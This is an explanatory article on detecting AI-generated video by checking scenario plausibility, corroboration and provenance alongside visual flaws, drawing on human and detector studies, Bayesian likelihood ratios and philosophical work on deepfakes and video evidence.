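# Detecting AI-generated video by real-world implausibility rather than visual flaws

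## Generated video and the kinds of evidence against it

AI-generated video is footage that an AI model has made wholly or largely by itself, usually from a written description or a still picture. Detecting it means deciding whether a clip came from a model or a camera. One broad approach is to look for flaws the model left in the picture, such as a warped hand or a garbled sign. The other is to ask whether the event, the way it was filmed and the clip's history fit what is known about the world.

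A video that circulated in June 2025 shows how many separate questions this involves. It appeared to show an Israeli missile hitting Evin Prison in Tehran. Israel did strike the prison that month, but the footage was synthetic: somebody had generated it from a photograph dating from 2023. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network publishes for reporters, lists the clues that gave it away. The shrubs had no leaves although it was supposedly summer, details matched too perfectly to be chance, and the timing was impossible. A checker who met the clip on the day could have asked:

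- Do any edges, faces or letters melt or change shape between frames?
- Do the flash, the smoke and the debris behave as they would in an explosion?
- Why would a camera have been pointing at that spot at that moment?
- Do the plants and buildings match the prison as it stood in June 2025?
- Did anyone else film or report the same blast?
- Who posted the clip first, and does an older copy of any frame exist?

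The answers can differ. Someone who asked only whether Israel had hit Evin would have found ample confirmation and might well have accepted the clip as real.

### How a generator makes a clip

Most current generators use a technique called diffusion. Engineers take a very large collection of real clips with written descriptions and add random noise to the clips, anything from a light grain to pure static. A neural network receives a noisy clip with its description and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise that was added. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure static. At each step, the network estimates the noise, guided by the user's text, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. The steps repeat until a clean clip remains.

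Unlike a still image, a video must stay consistent over time. *Detecting AI-Generated Video*, a survey of 221 works by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how diffusion video generators add a model of change between frames to methods first built for still images. Another family of generators cuts video into small blocks, called tokens, and learns either to predict the next block from earlier ones or to fill in blocks hidden during training. Image-to-video generators work in much the same way but also take a picture as a starting point, often as the first frame. Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, also generates dialogue and sound effects together with the picture and can make several shots, cuts included, in a single pass, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

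This procedure doesn't require a map of the place, the weight of the objects or the date. The network learns regularities in how filmed scenes look, including a good deal of physics, since in most footage dropped things fall and shadows stay attached to the objects that cast them. Developers are trying to make generated video follow physics more closely. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented that model as "more physically accurate" than earlier systems. But a generator can render a convincing Tehran street without any record of what stood there last week. This is the main reason to expect that checking videos against facts about the world might remain useful for longer than looking for visual flaws.

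OpenAI withdrew Sora 2 on April 26, 2026, although The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that it may return. As of December 2026, the leading generators come largely from Google and Chinese companies. Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on November 5. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that it makes clips of up to 15 seconds and lets users revise them in conversation. It reached the top of both video rankings on Arena, a site where people vote on outputs without knowing which model made them, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a comparative test of four rival generators. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh on Arena's video list for the week of November 9 to 15, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. 杨, in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, reports that Kling 4.0, from the video company Kuaishou, generates 30 seconds at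 a time and can extend a clip to two minutes.

The newest of the group is MAGI-2, from the start-up Sand.ai. It took first place for image-to-video at the testing firm Artificial Analysis in late November, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). A 30-second high-definition clip costs 15 yuan, about two US dollars. Sand.ai plans to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone with the hardware run it themselves. Google's Veo 3.1 and Runway's Gen-4.5 also remain in use for short shots, according to Fernandez's *Les leaders de la vidéo générée par IA* (2026). Arena and Artificial Analysis both rank generators by which clips voters prefer, not by which clips deceive them.

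### Face swaps, edits and false captions

A misleading video may be only partly generated. A face swap replaces one person's face in a real recording and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Redubbing alters the mouth to fit new speech. Hou and colleagues distinguish both from full synthesis because the three kinds of video leave different evidence. A swap tends to leave traces around the altered region, while a redub has to keep voice, lips and identity consistent. A wholly generated clip has no boundary between original and altered material, so in their view checking has to shift towards long-range coherence, factual plausibility and provenance.

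This also makes reasoning about the scene less useful for detecting a face swap. The weather, street signs and shadows in a swapped clip are right because a camera recorded them. A checker can still ask whether the person was there and would have said those words.

Ordinary editing can make a video misleading without AI. In May 2019, somebody slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to 75% of its speed and altered the pitch, so that she seemed drunk. Even an unedited recording can mislead. GIJN describes the case of Claudia Muro, a nanny who spent 29 months in jail after a security camera with a low frame rate made gentle movements look violent.

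The simplest method is to attach a false caption to genuine footage. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak et al., 2024) provides good evidence of how common this is for still images. In the study, 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks, some dating back to the 1990s. The raters assumed each fact check was correct and recorded what media the false claim relied on and, for images, how someone had made them misleading. About 80% of recent claims relied on media, and from 2022 video became the most common kind, eventually appearing in more than 60% of the claims that used media.

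False context was the most common image manipulation in every period with enough data. In a typical example, people passed off a photograph of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Images that merely carried a written claim came next, and altered or synthetic pictures came last. AI-generated content was rare until the spring of 2023, but by the end of data collection that November, AI images were nearly as common as conventional photo edits.

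The survey sorts only images in detail and includes only claims that fact-checkers chose to take up. Its raters could record an image as AI-made only if the fact check identified it as such, and its data are three years old. Because of these limits, it cannot establish what share of misleading videos in 2026 is AI-generated. It does show that asking only whether an AI made something is too narrow. A perfect AI detector would have correctly classified the Singapore photograph as real, but the claim about Kenya would still have been false.

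### Five kinds of evidence

The questions about the Evin clip draw on five kinds of evidence. The most familiar is the visual artifact, a flaw the generator leaves in the picture. Artifacts are becoming rarer, but DoNews reported in November 2026 that creators still complained of a lead character whose face changed between shots and of shop signs in gibberish Chinese.

A video is physically consistent if its motion, sound, light and geometry could occur together in one real scene. DoNews gives examples of failures, such as noodles that turn unnaturally when a character lifts them with chopsticks and fight scenes in which the blows have no force. The movement can be wrong even when every frame looks clean.

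Scenario plausibility depends on how people and institutions behave. Both the event and the existence of footage of it have to make sense. Some of the checks GIJN recommends are of this type, such as being suspicious of a disaster victim with perfect hair or a protest leader in flawless make-up, even if the image has no visual flaws.

Corroboration is evidence outside the clip that the event did or did not happen, such as other footage, news reports, maps and records. The absence of other footage can also count as evidence if many people would have filmed a real event. Provenance is the clip's own history, which a checker learns from the accounts that posted it, earlier copies, and any watermarks or signed metadata. The 2023 photograph behind the Evin clip is evidence of provenance, and finding it was fairly lucky. Dufour and colleagues point out that a reverse image search, which looks for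 earlier copies of a picture online, cannot recover the original of an AI image because there is none. The Evin clip was an exception because its maker started from an existing photograph.

A checker with only the clip and no internet connection can examine artifacts and physical consistency. Corroboration requires outside sources, as does most work on provenance, although the file may contain metadata. Judging scenario plausibility can be done without a search, but it depends on knowledge the clip doesn't supply, such as how prisons and news crews operate or how wild animals behave.

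These kinds of evidence overlap. A shadow on the wrong side of a wall is visible in the picture, but it is wrong only because light travels in straight lines. The bare shrubs at Evin were also visible and looked normal as shrubs, but they were wrong for Tehran in June. Hou and colleagues illustrate their survey with a generated clip of a figure skater who has a cat on her head. The cat moves in defiance of gravity and balance, and the boards around the rink carry the names of sponsors that do not exist. They class both faults under world knowledge, although noticing the cat's movement takes only a sense of how bodies move, while somebody has to look up the sponsors. If the names had been illegible squiggles, they would have been plain artifacts.

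It is most useful to sort such cases by the standard each fault violates, rather than by where the checker sees it. A better generator will spell the sponsors' names correctly, but better rendering alone will not put leaves on the shrubs at Evin, because the source photograph had none and nothing prompted the software to add them. A careful forger could have asked for leaves, so the clue depended on the forger's carelessness as well as the software's limits.

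### Counting the mistakes

Whatever evidence a checker or a piece of software uses, it can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a real clip judged to be generated, and a miss is a generated clip judged to be real. Suppose that a detector examines 100 clips, of which 20 are generated:

| | Judged generated | Judged real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated clips | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Real clips | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
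| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 15 plus 72 out of 100, or 87%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that labeled every clip real would reach 80% on the same set while detecting none of the generated ones.

The share of generated clips in the set, here 20%, is the base rate, and it largely determines how far a flag can be trusted. In the table, 15 of the 23 flagged clips are generated, about 65%. Suppose the same detector runs on 1,000 clips, of which only 20 are generated. It still flags 15 of the generated clips and one in ten of the real ones, but there are now 980 real clips, so it wrongly flags 98. Only 15 of its 113 flags are correct, about 13%, even though its accuracy has risen to almost 90%. The detector's likelihood ratio is the same in both sets, with a flag 7.5 times as probable for a generated clip as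 for a real one.

Many detectors give each clip a score for how suspect it is and leave the user to choose the cut-off. Researchers often rate these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random generated clip scores as more suspect than a random real one. The 100 clips above make 1,600 such pairs (20 times 80). If the generated clip has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 90%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the base rate or on any cut-off. For the same reason, a newsroom cannot use it to work out how many real clips it will reject at its chosen cut-off.

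## How much visible flaws still reveal

In January 2026 the company Runway tested whether people could distinguish real footage from clips made by its own generator, Gen-4.5. Each of 1,043 participants watched 20 five-second clips, half of them real, and judged them one at a time. Runway's *The Turing Reel* reports an overall accuracy of 57.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on faces, hands and human actions (58 to 65%) and worse than chance on animals and architecture (45 to 47%).

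Runway has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Gen-4.5, the generator that fooled people. But its method was fairly strict, since it gave the model the first frame of each stock clip and kept the first output instead of picking the most convincing of several.

The company also announced that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the two apart. It based this on the fact that only 99 people (9.5%) got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Someone guessing would reach that score about 2% of the time. But if all 1,043 participants had a 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 8% would reach it by luck. Most of the 99 could therefore have been ordinary viewers, and the test results aren't enough to tell whether a skilled minority exists.

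### Independent tests

Researchers who don't sell a video generator have found somewhat higher accuracy. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults on 18 short, silent, looping clips of everyday scenes. Half were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and the researchers had screened these for realism. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. The weakest quarter averaged 45% and the best quarter 82%, though with so few clips each, luck probably accounts for most of that spread. Participants overestimated their own rank by an average of 13 percentile points, and the weakest quarter had expected to get 59% right.

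*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) compared three ways of making a clip. Its 87 participants judged 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds and got 60% right. They caught 79% of the clips that LTX had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which Wan VACE had extended a real clip beyond its original frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. Each method relied largely on a different model, so these figures don't show that animated stills are easy to spot in general. Each method also had only six clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts.

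*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite for animated stills. The benchmark's clips are silent, last five seconds and show one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Its fakes come from seven recent generators. The study tested an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 animated from a real first frame, compared with 45.4% of those it made from text. The gap was similar for Wan 2.2, but not for HunyuanVideo 1.5.

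Across all seven generators, the volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24.0% of the real clips for fakes. If they had been guessing, those two rates would have been about equal. Shykula and colleagues therefore undersell the volunteers by calling their detection rate barely above chance and subtitling the paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". But the volunteers caught only 25.2% of the animated LTX clips, about what they would have caught by guessing.

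Two further benchmarks use material closer to what fact-checkers handle. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 reviewers judged scenes of war, disaster and other emergencies, including fakes that nine generators had made from real frames. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked 225 people about 22 clips, compressed to mimic sharing between social platforms. The 13 AI specialists in the group did no better than the undergraduates.

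| Study | Generators | Clips | Judges | Generated clips caught | Real clips called generated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Gen-4.5 | 5 seconds, stock footage | 1,043 | 56% | 42% | 1.3 |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | Short, everyday scenes | 973 | 62% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX, Wan VACE | 8–12 seconds, film, history, nature | 87 | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
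| Shykula and colleagues | Seven, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0 | 5 seconds, public speaking | About 118 | 53% | 24% | 2.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Nine, including Seedance 2.0 and Kling | Crisis scenes | 20 | 60% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Wan 2.2, Hunyuan 1.5, LTX-2 and editing tools | Compressed as if reposted | 225 | 45% | 33% | 1.3 |

The last column shows how strongly one ordinary viewer's verdict of "generated" counts as evidence, and in every study it is weak evidence. If 20% of the clips in a feed are generated, a verdict with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability that a flagged clip is generated to one in three. That is enough to justify checking the clip further, but acting on the verdict alone would be a mistake.

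### One clip or two

In *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), 36 observers compared two clips played in succession, one recorded by an ordinary user and one AI-generated, and reliably picked the synthetic one. They were most accurate when they could see the picture and least accurate when they had only the sound. Eye tracking showed that they noticed unnatural movement in people and animals more than texture flaws.

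The task explains part of the difference. Suppose a viewer's suspicion varies from clip to clip along a bell curve, and that its average is d′ standard deviations higher for generated clips than for real ones. A viewer who sees one clip calls it generated if their suspicion is above some cut-off. The best cut-off is halfway between the two averages, and the chance of being right is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average.

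A viewer who sees a real clip and a generated one together can pick the more suspicious of the two. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of being right rises to Φ(d′/√2). Xue and colleagues measured a d′ of 0.66. That predicts 63% accuracy on single clips, close to what their participants scored, and 68% on pairs, with no change in the viewers' ability to tell real from generated. Accuracy on pairs also equals the viewer's AUROC, so a person's accuracy on single clips should not be compared directly with a detector's AUROC.

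People who are too trusting or too suspicious lose accuracy on single clips because they set a bad cut-off for calling a clip fake. With a pair, they don't need a cut-off because they only have to choose which clip is more likely to be fake. They also know that one clip is fake and have a real one to compare it with.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) lists forced choice between two options among the test conditions that don't exist in everyday viewing. In its survey, which imitated a news feed, 1,276 people scored 50.7% on silent video and 54.5% on video with sound, even though the fakes came from older generators. Klein's result is good evidence that generated clips still contained visible flaws in 2026, but it doesn't show how often a viewer would notice them in a single clip without warning.

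### Where viewers look

A visible flaw helps viewers only if they look at it. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people watched five-second clips of scenes such as rolling balls, liquids and wildlife while a camera tracked their eyes. The AI-generated clips came from Veo 3.1. Participants only described each clip in the first half of the session, then judged whether each clip was AI-generated in the second half. They were right 66.4% of the time.

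Viewers' eyes moved in almost the same way over real and generated clips. But people who took a generated clip for real had looked at significantly more points in it than people who called it generated. The researchers suggest that viewers scan for a flaw, stop when they find one, and settle for "real" when they don't. In one clip, a tennis ball slowly turned from green to brown while an orange ball rolled quickly across the table, and the people who were fooled had mostly looked elsewhere.

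In a follow-up, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people each Veo 3.1 clip twice before asking them to judge it. Accuracy was 78.4%. The earlier group had reached 70.8% on the same type of physics footage, which is the fairest comparison, so the second viewing may have added about eight percentage points. One generated clip showed a dispenser pouring grapefruit juice. On the first viewing people watched the stream, and on the second they looked more at the liquid level, which didn't change as the juice poured.

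In this experiment, even on the first viewing, people explored real scenes more widely and kept returning to the same few spots in generated ones. The finding that gaze depends more on whether viewers believe a clip is real than on whether it is may therefore depend on the clips used in the first experiment. Both studies still suggest that some of the misses in the table are failures of attention, which a slower look can correct.

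### Why the flaws fade

Research on the flaws that viewers notice in generated video also helps developers remove those flaws. Klein and colleagues offer their results as guidance for improving generators. Shi and colleagues used their gaze data to build a program that predicts how realistic a generated clip looks to people, and they intend it for evaluating generators.

Shykula and colleagues provide the clearest sign of progress, because they had the same volunteers judge clips from three collections. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two sets made largely by swapping or animating faces, but only 52.6% of the fully generated clips in *DF26*. They recognized real clips about equally well in all three.

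But newer or higher-rated generators evidently do not always deceive people more often. The volunteers caught 75.2% of clips from Wan 2.6 but only 52.1% of those that its predecessor, Wan 2.2, made from text. Voters at Artificial Analysis rated Grok Imagine 1.0 highest of the seven generators, yet the volunteers caught its clips most often, at 76.5%.

Detection software can fail on generators it wasn't trained on, because it learns whatever separates the real clips from the fakes in its training set, which may be a pattern specific to one generator. *HumanForge* (2026), a benchmark with 16 sources of fakes, includes an extreme case. A detector trained only on clips from Kling was right 98.75% of the time on Kling, but exactly 50% of the time on 13 of the other 15 sources. A version trained on Veo scored over 90% on Kling and two other sources, but was still close to guessing on most of the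 rest.

Established detectors show the same pattern. Shykula and colleagues tested nine, all trained on a face-manipulation set from 2019. The best had an AUROC of 69.7% on *DF26*, compared with 89.9% on an older set. Another fell from 94.3% to 49.8%. On some generators the scores were far below 50%, meaning the detector generally rated the generated clips as less suspicious than the real ones. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors that had AUROCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on public test sets. On the crisis footage, the same detectors averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%.

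Training on newer data can reverse some of this decline. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUROC rose to at least 93% on Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, none of which were in its training data. Its result on Kling 3.0 did not improve. Retraining it on LTX clips instead made it slightly worse on average, so newer examples don't always help.

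Sharing a video also destroys evidence, because platforms re-encode uploads to save space and the encoder discards fine detail that viewers barely notice. Some generators leave their most consistent traces in that detail, such as faint noise over smooth areas like sky and smoke. Liu and colleagues measured the loss by putting the same clips through simulated uploads to Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp and other platforms. The AUROC of a detector called WaveRep fell from 93% before compression to close to 50% after five rounds. Compression barely affected D3, which measures how the content changes from frame to frame, but its AUROC was only near 69% throughout.

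Real footage has visible flaws too. Phone cameras drift in and out of focus, skew fast-moving objects and produce grain in poor light. D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real clips with such effects than on ordinary ones. Flaws can also affect human judgment. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), viewers found a real educational video less credible after the researchers laid a ghostly duplicate over the picture without using AI.

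### What the picture still shows

Looking for visible flaws still works well against some generators. In Liang's benchmark, people caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, Wan 2.6 and OmniWeaving, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. A checker rarely knows which generator made a clip, so the average detection rate matters more than the best case.

People and software also detect different flaws. The animated LTX 2.3 clips that volunteers could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for software, and three detectors had AUROCs of 80 to 84% on them. It therefore makes sense to use both, and to run the software on the earliest copy available. WaveRep scored 93% on video from new generators. A newsroom that obtains the original file from the uploader may get much of that benefit, but it can expect almost none from a copy that has passed through several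 platforms.

Detectors with a strict cut-off can still produce a useful alarm. At its standard setting, WaveRep flagged 11.9% of the fakes in Liu's benchmark and 0.5% of the real clips, a likelihood ratio of about 24. That is far higher than the ratio for any group of viewers in the table. But if 20 of 1,000 clips are generated, it will flag two or three of them along with about five real ones. It will also miss 88% of the fakes, so passing barely lowers the chance that a clip is fake. None of the 18 detectors that Liu and colleagues tested caught more than 15% of the fakes when false alarms were limited to 1% of real clips.

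Much the same is true of people looking for flaws. An impression that a clip looks too smooth is weak evidence that it was generated, because compression and phone cameras also change how footage looks. A ball that changes color while lying on a table is much stronger evidence, because very few real recordings could show that. Finding no such flaw proves little, since 633 generated clips in Liang's benchmark were judged real by all five people who viewed them.

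## How implausibility counts as evidence

Viewers often doubt a video because something in it seems unlikely, such as a person standing very close to a bear or someone filming calmly while a roof falls in. Such an oddity is evidence that the video is generated only if oddities like it are more common in generated videos than in real ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common they are.

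Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let G mean that the clip is generated, R that it is real, and E that it contains the oddity. The vertical bar means "given".

P(G | E) / P(R | E) = [P(G) / P(R)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | R)]

The odds after noticing the oddity equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds beforehand come from the base rate.

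Suppose one clip in five is generated, so the odds that a clip is generated are 1 to 4. A viewer could object "nobody would do that" to 60% of generated clips and 40% of real ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. When the objection applies, the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%. Counting clips gives the same answer. In a set of 100, the objection applies to 12 of the 20 generated clips and 32 of the 80 real ones, so only 12 of those 44 clips are generated.

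Some oddities almost never occur in real footage. The invented sponsors in Hou and colleagues' skating clip are an example. Suppose that 10% of generated clips contain a fault like this, but only one real clip in 1,000 does:

| Oddity | Generated clips with it | Real clips with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake if present | Chance of a fake if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody would do that" | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% |
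| Sponsors that do not exist | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 96% | 18% |

The invented sponsors are far stronger evidence, even though only one generated clip in ten has them, mainly because they are so rare in real clips. To judge an oddity, a checker should therefore first consider how often people behave that way in real footage.

### Why real viral clips are improbable too

Suppose that in one week people upload 10 million real clips and 5,000 generated ones, and that one in 1,000 of the real clips and half of the generated ones are astonishing. The odds that a randomly chosen upload is generated are 1 to 2,000. Learning that it is astonishing multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 500, and raises them to 1 to 4, so surprise is strong evidence among all uploads. However, people share clips because they are surprising, so the real videos that spread are mostly of improbable things.

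But suppose that only the astonishing clips spread. A checker who works on viral video will see 10,000 real clips and 2,500 generated ones. The base rate of one in five already includes the effect of surprise. If the checker multiplies by 500 again, the odds that a clip is generated become 125 to 1 for every clip, and a checker who therefore labels them all as generated will be wrong four times in five.

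Selection has much less effect on details that aren't the reason people share a clip. People shared the Evin Prison video because of the explosion, not the leafless shrubs. Bare shrubs are therefore no more common in widely shared real footage than in real footage generally, so they keep their full value as evidence of a fake. This is a good reason to check the background of a startling clip before arguing about the startling part.

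### Rare events and missing traces

The rarity of an event and the absence of other signs that it happened are different kinds of evidence against a video, though people often confuse them. Take a clip of a tiger walking down a shopping street. Tigers rarely escape, but that is also why people would share a real recording of one, so rarity counts for little among clips that have already spread. However, a tiger in a shopping street would also bring police, news reports and videos from other phones. If a careful search finds none of these, their absence can be strong evidence that the clip is fake, because a real tiger would very rarely leave no other trace, while an invented one usually would.

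*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Joshua Habgood-Coote, 2023) discusses this kind of reasoning, which the philosopher Sandy Goldberg summed up as "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Someone who reasons this way depends on newspapers, gossip and broadcasters to pass on such news in good time, rather than on any one witness. The argument is therefore weak for a quarrel in a private kitchen, or for anything that happened ten minutes ago.

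Arguing from a lack of footage also fails if nobody has looked properly. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that more than 100 reporters had been present and no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him grabbing her, as Regina Rini recounts in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020).

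### Oddities with a common cause

Several objections to a clip can look more convincing together than they are. Suppose a video shows a cyclist narrowly escaping a falling crane, and a viewer notes that the camera was already pointing at the spot, that the picture never shakes and that nobody behind the camera reacts. Suppose each of these is true of 60% of generated clips and 20% of real ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three were independent, the viewer could multiply their ratios to get 27, and the chance that the clip is generated would rise from an initial 20% to 87%.

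But an unattended security camera would explain all three features. If the same 20% of real clips have all three, and the features also go together in generated clips, the combined ratio is still only 3 and the chance that the clip is generated is 43%. The correct method is to take the clips in which the camera was already pointing at the spot and measure how much more often the generated ones are steady than the real ones. If a mounted camera accounts for both features, steadiness adds almost no evidence that a clip is generated.

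The same problem arises with facts about place and time. A real recording from an earlier year with a false caption would explain trees in the wrong season, a shop that closed years ago and a complete lack of news reports, however damning these look together. They are good evidence against the caption, but they do little to show that the clip is generated.

### Weighing a report against the event

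David Hume addressed a version of this problem in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he asked when anyone should believe a report of a miracle. He reasoned that experience is the only guide to what is probable. Experience of the laws of nature has been uniform, so it counts as fully as experience can against an event that would break one. Experience also gives people reason to trust witnesses, but witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should therefore consider whether the event or a false report would be more unlikely, and "always reject the greater miracle". Hume also claimed that no miracle in history had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense and integrity.

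In terms of probability, a report makes an event more likely than not only if

P(event) × P(report | event) > P(no event) × P(report | no event)

For a very rare event, P(no event) is close to 1. Even if a witness would be certain to report the event, the report is more likely to be true than false only if the event is more probable than a false report.

Parsons (2019), in *Hume’s Beautiful Argument*, admires this reasoning but notes that many commentators have criticized it harshly. One familiar objection is that people routinely believe reports of very improbable events, and are right to. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 482,913 has won a lottery with a million tickets, and that it misprints one winning number in 100. A misprint is 10,000 times more probable than a win for that ticket, yet the report is 99% likely to be right, because a misprint could have produced any of the 999,999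 losing numbers. The probability of the win should therefore be compared with the probability of a misprint giving this particular number, which is only about one in 100 million.

A clip of an unlikely event can be credible if a faker would have had no more reason to invent that event than countless others. Harris (2022) similarly argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes threaten some knowledge more than others. Plenty of people would like a video of a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the same politician uttering a platitude. The argument is sound, although cheap generators weaken it. Harris notes that some people publish fake news just to attract web traffic, and a harmless but astonishing animal clip can do that too. The study questions *Hume on Miracles* take up Hume's belief that people who reject a mildly unusual story are readier to accept an utterly absurd one.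 If he was right, fakers have good reason to depict extraordinary events.

People easily underestimate the chance that a report is false. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched for photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. In Rini's account, Kodak's technicians found no signs of fakery but refused to certify the pictures. Conan Doyle then considered whether the girls had posed cardboard drawings, and rejected the idea because one of them had a frank nature and drew fairies badly. He had reasoned about the people and the circumstances as well as the pictures, but sixty years later the women admitted that they had used cardboard drawings.

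### What cheap fakes do to video evidence

For most of the history of film, Hume's comparison favored video, because convincing fakes took so much time and money. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) gives this as part of the reason people trust recordings, and reports the philosopher Don Fallis's warning that videos will carry less information once fakes are cheap and easy to make. Fallis developed the warning into a formal argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). "Deepfake" then mainly meant an AI face swap, but the argument applies equally to wholly generated video.

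Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set out how Fallis measures information. A video carries the information that an event happened if such a video is more probable when the event happened than when it did not. The amount depends on the ratio

P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

This is also a likelihood ratio, but for whether the event happened rather than whether a camera recorded it. The answers can differ, as they did at Evin.

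Fallis's next premise is that deepfakes raise the probability that a video of an event will exist when the event never happened. This increases the denominator of the ratio, so the ratio falls and even genuine videos become weaker evidence. He compares this to harmless snakes with the same bright bands as venomous coral snakes. As the harmless snakes become more common, a predator can learn less from the bands, even though the coral snakes have not changed. In Atencia-Linares and Artiga's illustration, the probability that a video of a politician committing a crime is true falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The odds therefore fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so if nothing else has changed, the ratio is a ninth of what it was.

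If Fallis is right, an event's plausibility matters more than it used to. Suppose the odds that an event happened are 1 to 1,000 before anyone sees a video of it. A video with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises the probability to about 91%. With a ratio of 10, the probability is only about 1%, and a checker needs other evidence to believe the event happened.

Some philosophers worry that viewers could lose knowledge even while fakes are rare. They call a belief safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that if a viewer could easily have come across a single sophisticated deepfake, their beliefs from video may be unsafe, even though the vast majority are true. Safety matters for whether the viewer knows something, but an editor deciding whether to publish can usually work with probabilities.

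Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in video, but deny that the threat is serious. They point out that animal signals survive a good deal of cheating, and identify four things that keep signals honest:

- Sender and receiver often want the same thing, as when someone photographs a flat to rent it out.
- Some signals are hard to fake because of how they arise, and an automatic camera leaves its user little room to interfere.
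- Faking costs more than honesty.
- Others punish cheats, as newspapers do when a photographer alters a picture.

The point about cost is now the most outdated. In 2022, making a convincing deepfake required a powerful graphics processor, editing skill and a large stock of footage of the target. Somebody using a generator such as MAGI-2 now needs none of these and pays very little. Shared interests and punishment still discourage deception, but mainly where people know who is sending the video. Harris reaches a compatible conclusion, that viewers can still learn from video if they get it through channels they have reason to trust.

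### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini thinks a greater danger is that people will stop trusting real recordings. She argues that it is reasonable to rely on testimony, meaning what other people tell us, partly because those who lie or speak carelessly risk their reputations, and recordings increase that risk. In 1974, after Richard Nixon had denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, a tape from his office revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. Rini thinks recordings matter even more for their everyday effect than for such dramatic corrections, because people describe public events more carefully when they know somebody may have recorded those events.

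She thinks recordings can play this role only because people treat them almost like seeing the event for themselves. She expects a series of public disputes in which someone plausibly dismisses an authoritative-looking recording as a deepfake. After enough of these, a recording will have no more authority than the word of the person who supplied it. It will no longer settle disagreements between witnesses, and people will have less reason to be truthful.

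One might object that Photoshop has made photographs easy to alter for decades without any such collapse. Rini replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, that machine learning lets fakers flood the public with conflicting versions of an event, and that video has helped sustain trust in photographs, since people who doubt a photograph ask to see the video. Most important for fact-checkers, she argues that the two videos of Lewandowski were convincing because nobody could have faked them overnight. Someone can now generate a second angle within minutes, so extra footage is good corroboration only if the checker can establish that it came from an independent source.

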